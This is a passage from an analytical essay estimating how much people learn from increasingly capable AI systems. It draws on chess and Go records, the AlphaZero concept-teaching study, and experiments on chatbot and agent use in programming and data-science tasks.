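ln(learning speed) = constant + φ·ln(prior understanding) + β·ln(A when the explainer came out)

Both exponents are then slopes that a standard regression can estimate. Suppose the newest explainer came out two years after the oldest, during which A grew 64-fold, and learners gained the following number of units in ten hours:

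| Prior understanding | Oldest explainer | Newest explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10.0 | 23.0 |
| 400 units | 15.2 | 34.8 |

Learners with four times the prior understanding gained 1.52 times as much, so φ is ln(1.52)/ln(4), or 0.3. The newest explainer helped people learn 2.3 times as much as the oldest, so β is ln(2.3)/ln(64), or 0.2.

The estimate of β depends on how fast A grows. If A doubled every seven months instead of every four, the same 2.3-fold improvement would give a β of 0.35. But the rate of improvement, about 1.5-fold a year, does not depend on A. Together with φ, this rate determines how fast understanding would grow in the long run, so researchers need A only to judge whether that growth is fast enough.

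If both exponents were close to zero, the constant-factor model would be roughly right for this kind of learning. If only φ were positive, and below 1, a single tool would still have only a level effect. A positive β would favour the growth-rate model, and people would keep pace if β + φ reached 1. A negative β would support Eliav's worry, perhaps because learners do less of the thinking themselves when they use newer explainers.

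The pattern across generations may matter as much as the average slope. Smaller gains from each new explainer would suggest that learners are approaching the limit from Amdahl's law. If newer explainers helped beginners much more than experts, a single β would be misleading, and the growth equation would need another term.

Small effects would be hard to detect. If β were 0.05, people would learn only 23 per cent more with the newest explainer than with the oldest. If learners' gains typically varied by half the average, researchers would need roughly a hundred people in each group to detect that difference reliably. In a smaller study, they might find no difference and mistake that result for evidence of a constant factor.

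The choice of material also affects the result. Old and new models may explain a textbook theorem equally well, which would give a β near zero. On a difficult new proof, the old model may fail completely, which would make β look very large. The experiment therefore needs proofs at several levels of difficulty, and its estimate of β would still apply only to the models and proofs tested. It also measures individuals over weeks, so it would miss what a community gains over years by sharing knowledge.

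### Existing studies that come closest

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) is the closest existing study on β. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models assigned at random. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8 per cent. If explanations sped up learning at the same rate, β would be about 0.04 with A doubling every four months, or 0.07 with A doubling every seven months. If φ is 0.3, keeping pace would require a β of 0.7.

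This comparison is loose, because the participants used the model to finish work and did not have to learn anything. The estimate may also mix m with β. Merali assigned the group without AI to month zero on the time scale, so part of the 8 per cent may come from having any model at all. A more worrying finding for people who hope that β is large is that better models produced better work on their own, but the quality of the work people did with them did not improve. Merali concludes that users in effect cap what the models can achieve.

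Studies of teaching come closer to measuring human learning but provide little evidence about successive model generations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with no experience of tutoring mathematics could learn to respond to pupils' mistakes. Some received guidance that experts had put into words, and others received guidance that GPT-4o had derived from real tutoring conversations. GPT-4o's guidance narrowed the gap between novices and experts more. The groups had 85 to 99 people each after exclusions, and the researchers preregistered the study. However, the study gives no estimate of β or φ, because the guidance for novices came from only one model, experienced tutors were excluded, and the novices wrote their responses without a delay of weeks.

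*Language and Experience* (2025) compares how advice from a model and advice from other people affect players learning new games. The model's advice clearly helped people learn faster than experience alone, but its advantage over human advice was small and could have been due to chance. The study again compares having a tool with not having one.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) is more informative about φ because it separates learners by initial performance. Short explanations by experts helped those who started with higher scores, while longer explanations by language models were no better than learning alone. These subgroup results are exploratory. Other language models had rated the model-written explanations highly, which shows why ratings cannot replace a test.

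*ELI-Why* (2025) used human raters to judge whether explanations suited readers at primary school, high school or graduate level. GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level 50 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for explanations that laypeople selected. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

Merali's experiment could test β if participants learned something instead of completing a task, then returned a few weeks later to use what they had learned without the AI model.

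## What people have learned from stronger machines

Chess players have learned from computers for decades and Go players since 2016, and tournament records preserve almost every move they played. A modern program can grade all these moves, even those played long before it existed. The players also had to play without a machine's help, as the definition of U requires. But a grade measures only how good a move was, and a player can find a strong move without being able to explain it.

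### Ratings of chess players and engines

In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result between them. If one player is d points ahead, her expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means that she should score ten times as much as her opponent.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compares the ratings of the best human players with those of the best chess engines (programs) that players could use at home. Garry Kasparov had the top human rating in 1985, at 2720, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2872 in 2013 and again in 2019. The best engine was rated 2712 in 2002 and 2872 in 2006, so engines gained about as much in four years as the best humans had in 28. When Bilalić and colleagues wrote, Carlsen was rated 2851 and Stockfish 16, a free engine, was rated over 3550. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score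 about two points in a hundred games against it.

On these numbers, engines reached Carlsen's 2013 level in 2006, so the lag in 2013 was seven years. His rating was the same in 2019, which made the lag 13 years, and by 2024 it was about 18. The lag grew by about a year every year, as both the constant-factor model and saturation predict.

The length of this lag is uncertain because people earn their ratings against other people, while today's engines play mainly against each other, and a rating predicts results only within the pool of players it came from. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines, but it would make engines seem to have overtaken people about five years earlier. The growth of the lag is more reliable, because as long as the top human rating stays flat, the lag grows by a year every year, wherever the engine scale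 starts.

Players may still be improving even when their ratings are flat. If all players improved equally, their results against each other would stay the same, and so would their ratings.

### The quality of chess moves

Bilalić and colleagues measured improvement directly by comparing more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with Stockfish 16's moves. For each year they took the games of the 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best players under 20 and the 20 best over 65. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level largely know from theory, and everything after move 60.

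The curve Bilalić and colleagues fitted for the top players is flat until the mid- to late 1990s, rises until the early 2010s, then levels off and falls at the very end of the 2010s. The best young players made their largest gains in the late 1990s. The researchers summarise the record as mostly steady improvement with no distinct period of rapid progress, which fits the yearly averages better than the fitted curve. On either reading, the improvement in human play did not keep accelerating.

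Chess players were already improving before engines could help them. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Strittmatter and colleagues, who graded the moves of world champions and their opponents over more than a century, up to 2014. The quality of play rose steadily, and the rise sped up markedly in the mid- to late 1990s. Together with the later plateau, this suggests a level effect, meaning a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement.

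The record age for becoming a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, has a similar history:

| Year | Youngest grandmaster so far | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 15 years 6 months | |
| 1991 | 15 years 4 months | 2 months |
| 2002 | 12 years 7 months | 2 years 9 months |
| 2024 | 12 years 4 months | 3 months |

If these children had all started at age five, the time they needed would have fallen from about ten and a half years to a little over seven, a multiplier m of about 1.4. If AI output doubles every four months, a tool with that multiplier would gain people two months. But a record depends on a single child, and it can also fall because more children play or because they have more chances to earn the title.

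Besides engines, players in the 1990s also got powerful personal computers, large databases of games and the internet, so a teenager in Norway could study games that had once required a good library. The strength of the best engine correlates with the accuracy of the top players at 0.75, but any two series that rise over the same decades will correlate. A comparison by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Bilalić and colleagues cite, is better evidence that engines themselves helped. In the 1980s, West German players had access to chess computers and Soviet players mostly did not, and the West Germans improved more. The two countries also differed in other ways, and the comparison is evidence only about m.

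The period after 2006 is more informative about the coupling exponent β. Chess engines were by then stronger than any person, and they kept improving. In the late 2010s, a new kind appeared that used neural networks and had taught itself the game. If a stronger machine were a proportionally better teacher, the top players should have kept improving too, but their accuracy levelled off.

This suggests that β is close to zero for elite chess, with two reservations. First, engines became stronger without getting much better at explaining their play. They show a player the best move, the expected continuation and a score for who is winning, but give no reasons, so β might be higher for a system that can explain itself in words. Second, the data cover only a few years. An open-source engine of the new kind came out only in 2018, and the data end in 2021, after a year in which the pandemic disrupted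 tournaments.

The history also suggests that β is not constant. The first chess computers, on sale from 1977, were too weak to help the best players much. Those players seem to have gained most as engines reached and then passed their level, and less once engines were far ahead. If so, people would learn little from a machine until it was about as good as they were, and its further progress would add little.

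### Go after AlphaGo

Computers overtook people much more suddenly in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs became available in 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied how professional play changed. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman program, to grade more than 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021.

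A move's grade is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it loses compared with the best move. If the best move would give a player a 55 per cent chance of winning and she chooses one that gives her 52 per cent, the grade is 97. The typical grade hardly changed for 66 years, then clearly rose after 2016 and 2017.

The improvement was larger for novel moves. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that nobody had played before in the records. Their regression gives the following averages, in percentage points relative to familiar moves before the superhuman programs:

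| Type of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, players who left the known sequences usually played weaker moves. After AI, their new moves were almost as good as their familiar ones. They also left the known sequences earlier in the game than the long-term trend would predict.

Gains of this size matter because they add up. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if she gives away 0.6 points less on each, she saves up to 18 points of winning chances, though her opponent has improved too.

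Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves, which would add little to U. About 40 per cent of all human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 per cent also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 per cent of games have left every known sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if people had known them before AlphaGo.

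These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they can't rule out a milder form. A player may have learned a good move from another program, which would count as her own if KataGo slightly preferred a different one. She may also have memorised local patterns she can use in many positions without knowing why they work. Still, using an idea in a position nobody has seen before comes close to meeting the definition of understanding.

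A natural experiment supports the view that the programs caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues report that Shin and colleagues studied Korean professionals who had no access to the new programs during their military service. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Players may have stopped improving fairly soon. Bilalić and colleagues also describe a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of moves rose by over half a percentage point within a year of the first free program in early 2017, and levelled off in less than two years at two percentage points above the old level. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The programs kept getting stronger after that, so a plateau would again suggest a low β and a tool with a level effect.

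However, the grades are capped at 100, so a player who loses two points on a typical move can improve by at most two. Shin and colleagues' data end five years after AlphaGo's victory, too soon to tell a plateau from slow growth.

The 66 flat years are a problem for both sides of the argument about saturation. Professional players studied full-time, could build on each other's games and had a literature that grew every year, yet their opening moves barely improved, which is hard to reconcile with strong feedback from existing knowledge. They then improved within a few years of getting stronger machines to learn from, so the limit must have lain at least partly in what they had to learn from before. An observer in 2015 might reasonably have concluded instead that people were close to the limit of their ability.

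Shin and colleagues found that play in the first ten moves improved slightly and then declined in the 1980s. They suggest that experts may have found better openings, failed to recognise how good they were and gone back to worse ones. The effect is small and this explanation is speculative, but if it is right, a program that could grade those openings would have shown players that they were worth keeping.

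### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

Chess and Go players mostly had to work out for themselves why a program chose a move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find chess concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to human players. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations.

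The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and they represent it as a direction in the network's internal description of a position. They start from a position in which AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the lists of numbers that describe the position after t moves of the better and the worse line, they look for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

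v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Suppose the network used only three numbers, which were (2, 5, 1) after the better line and (2, 3, 4) after the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 for the better line and 3 for the worse, so the second number could represent a goal of AlphaZero's play. The weights (0, 0, 1) fail the condition because they give the better line only 1 and the worse line 4. The real lists have 16,384 numbers in one of the layers that the researchers searched.

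Most of the candidate concepts this method produces are useless. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes two filters. The first tests whether a concept is teachable. The researchers train a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, then check whether it chooses the same moves as the full program in new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second tests whether the concept is new, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games can reproduce it better than patterns from human games can. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

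One surviving concept concerns a position in which White's queen and rooks point at the black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to bring its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan takes longer and gives Black time to recover, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

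Four of the world's best grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the first ones, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated the plans.

Four people are too few to establish much. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. They may also have got better at this kind of puzzle through practice alone. The 2023 preprint says the results "show" an improvement, while the 2025 paper says they "suggest" one. The study also counted a move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it in a position chosen to illustrate the concept, which is an easier test than recognising the idea in a tournament game.

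The experiment is evidence against a strict ceiling on human understanding, since the best human experts could learn at least some of a superhuman machine's discoveries from examples, without any explanation in words. It does not show how much of the machine's knowledge they could learn this way, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable and chose pupils who probably had a shorter prerequisite distance to those concepts than anyone else.

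The researchers also measured how much faster the machine pupil learned from well-chosen examples. After 50 rounds of training on them, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play, or 200 to 2,000 times as many. Nobody has found a speedup close to that in human pupils, so this way of teaching may help machines far more than people.

### Whether more capable models pass on more

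None of these studies varies the quality of the explanations in words, which is what β is about. Merali's experiment compared language models of different ages but measured only how fast people finished tasks with them. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025) comes closer to measuring understanding, because its 118 participants first discussed with an AI model how to solve a problem and then had to carry out the solution without it.

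People tended to do better after talking to models with higher benchmark scores, which is consistent with a positive β. But some models helped people much more or much less than expected from their scores. This supports the view that reasoning and explaining are partly separate abilities.

The experiment still can't give a value for β. The participants solved the same problem they had just discussed, so a complete plan from a model could raise their results without teaching them anything they could use on the next problem. The models also differed in style, not just capability.

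### When help lowers understanding

A tool can also reduce what people learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups of 26. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used it before. One group could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts behind the tasks.

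The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without it. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 points are about 15 per cent of the total. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The group with AI did not finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is probably why they learned more.

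The average hides large differences in how people used the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants with AI into six patterns:

| How participants used the AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
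| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These scores average 51 per cent, which implies that the group without AI averaged about 67. If nobody knew any of the answers beforehand and both groups spent the same time, m was about 0.76. If everyone could have scored 20 per cent without doing the tasks, the group with AI learned the equivalent of 31 points and the group without it 47, and m was about 0.66.

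The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged 33 per cent. So even the people who used the chatbot to learn did not clearly learn faster than those who had no chatbot. But participants chose how they worked, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The most successful pattern also includes only two people.

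Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to spend time on understanding. The result therefore applies to people who learn on the job while trying to get something done. A student who uses the same chatbot to prepare for an exam might learn more with it than without it, as students with AI tutors did in earlier studies.

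An earlier pilot with 20 people found an even larger loss of understanding, though the group with AI did finish faster. In two other pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Any experiment of this kind has to solve this problem, because if researchers don't notice it, both groups will seem to learn at much the same rate, and m will look closer to 1 than it is.

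### Experts and novices with the same agent

Newer tools, such as agents, can do more of the work at once. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents than from chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot a question at least has to think about the problem. If they are right, β could be negative for people who use AI mainly to finish their work. With β at −0.1 and A doubling every four months, their learning would slow by about 19 per cent each year. Nobody has tested this by comparing older and newer tools on the same task.

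*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) examines how people work with such an agent, though without a comparison group. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. All used the same agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight had considerable experience in data science and 12 had less.

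The data did not record who had left, so participants needed a substitute measure, and the agent tended to build it from the same variables it then used for prediction. For example, it might count everyone with few meetings as likely to leave and then "predict" departures from the number of meetings. Such a model can appear more than 90 per cent accurate without providing any information about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had this error in theirs, and none of those 11 noticed it.

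Afterwards, the researchers asked participants up to five questions about the work, such as what the model used to make its predictions. Experts averaged 51 per cent and novices 22 per cent, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before he looked at the result. Expertise seems to have helped only those who stayed involved, and involvement had a correlation of 0.73 with understanding.

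Ma and colleagues classify seven of the 20 sessions as ending in understanding. Five of those seven participants were experts, four of whom had steered the agent's method and criticised its results, while the fifth had mainly asked questions. The other two were novices who had also asked questions, but one of them, a designer who spent the session asking about concepts and built nothing, could not recall the specifics afterwards.

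People with high scores for understanding had completed 30 per cent of the required work on average, compared with 76 per cent for the others. One designer sent the agent two requests, delivered a complete notebook and could not answer any of the questions about it. An expert who understood everything had completed an eighth of the task. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because someone who had built little had fewer decisions to explain.

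The pattern resembles the comprehension gap on a small scale. The agent adds to the work faster than its user can follow, so she can either slow it down or accept a growing backlog. The company in He and colleagues' code-review study faced the same choice and mostly responded by approving more changes without comment. In both cases, people had a deadline or target to meet for output and were not rewarded for understanding the work.

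The study cannot be used to estimate m or β, because everyone used the same agent and nobody worked without one. It doesn't show that φ is positive either, because experts may have already known what such a model normally contains. With 20 people from one company, chance could also explain much of the difference.

### Why the multiplier depends on its users

The constant-factor model treats the multiplier m as a property of the tool. These experiments suggest that m depends just as much on how people use the tool, and that it can be below 1. In the experiment with programmers, people who left the work to the chatbot learned about half as much as people without it, while people who used it to understand the work learned about as much as people without it. Half of the chatbot users fell into each group, so the average multiplier was about 0.75.

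A better tool could lower this average even if its explanations improved. Suppose a new version makes people who want to understand learn 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, but also does the work so well that 80 per cent of users leave everything to it, up from 50 per cent. The average multiplier falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7. A laboratory that tested only motivated learners would report that β was positive, while the whole community's understanding grew more slowly.

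If a company required its staff to explain an agent's work before using it, m could also rise without any change to the agent. If AI reasoning doubles every four months, an m of 0.75 means it overtakes people less than two months earlier than it would have without the tool. Raising m from 0.75 to 1.5 would delay that point by four months. Both effects come from a change in the level of human understanding, not in its growth rate.
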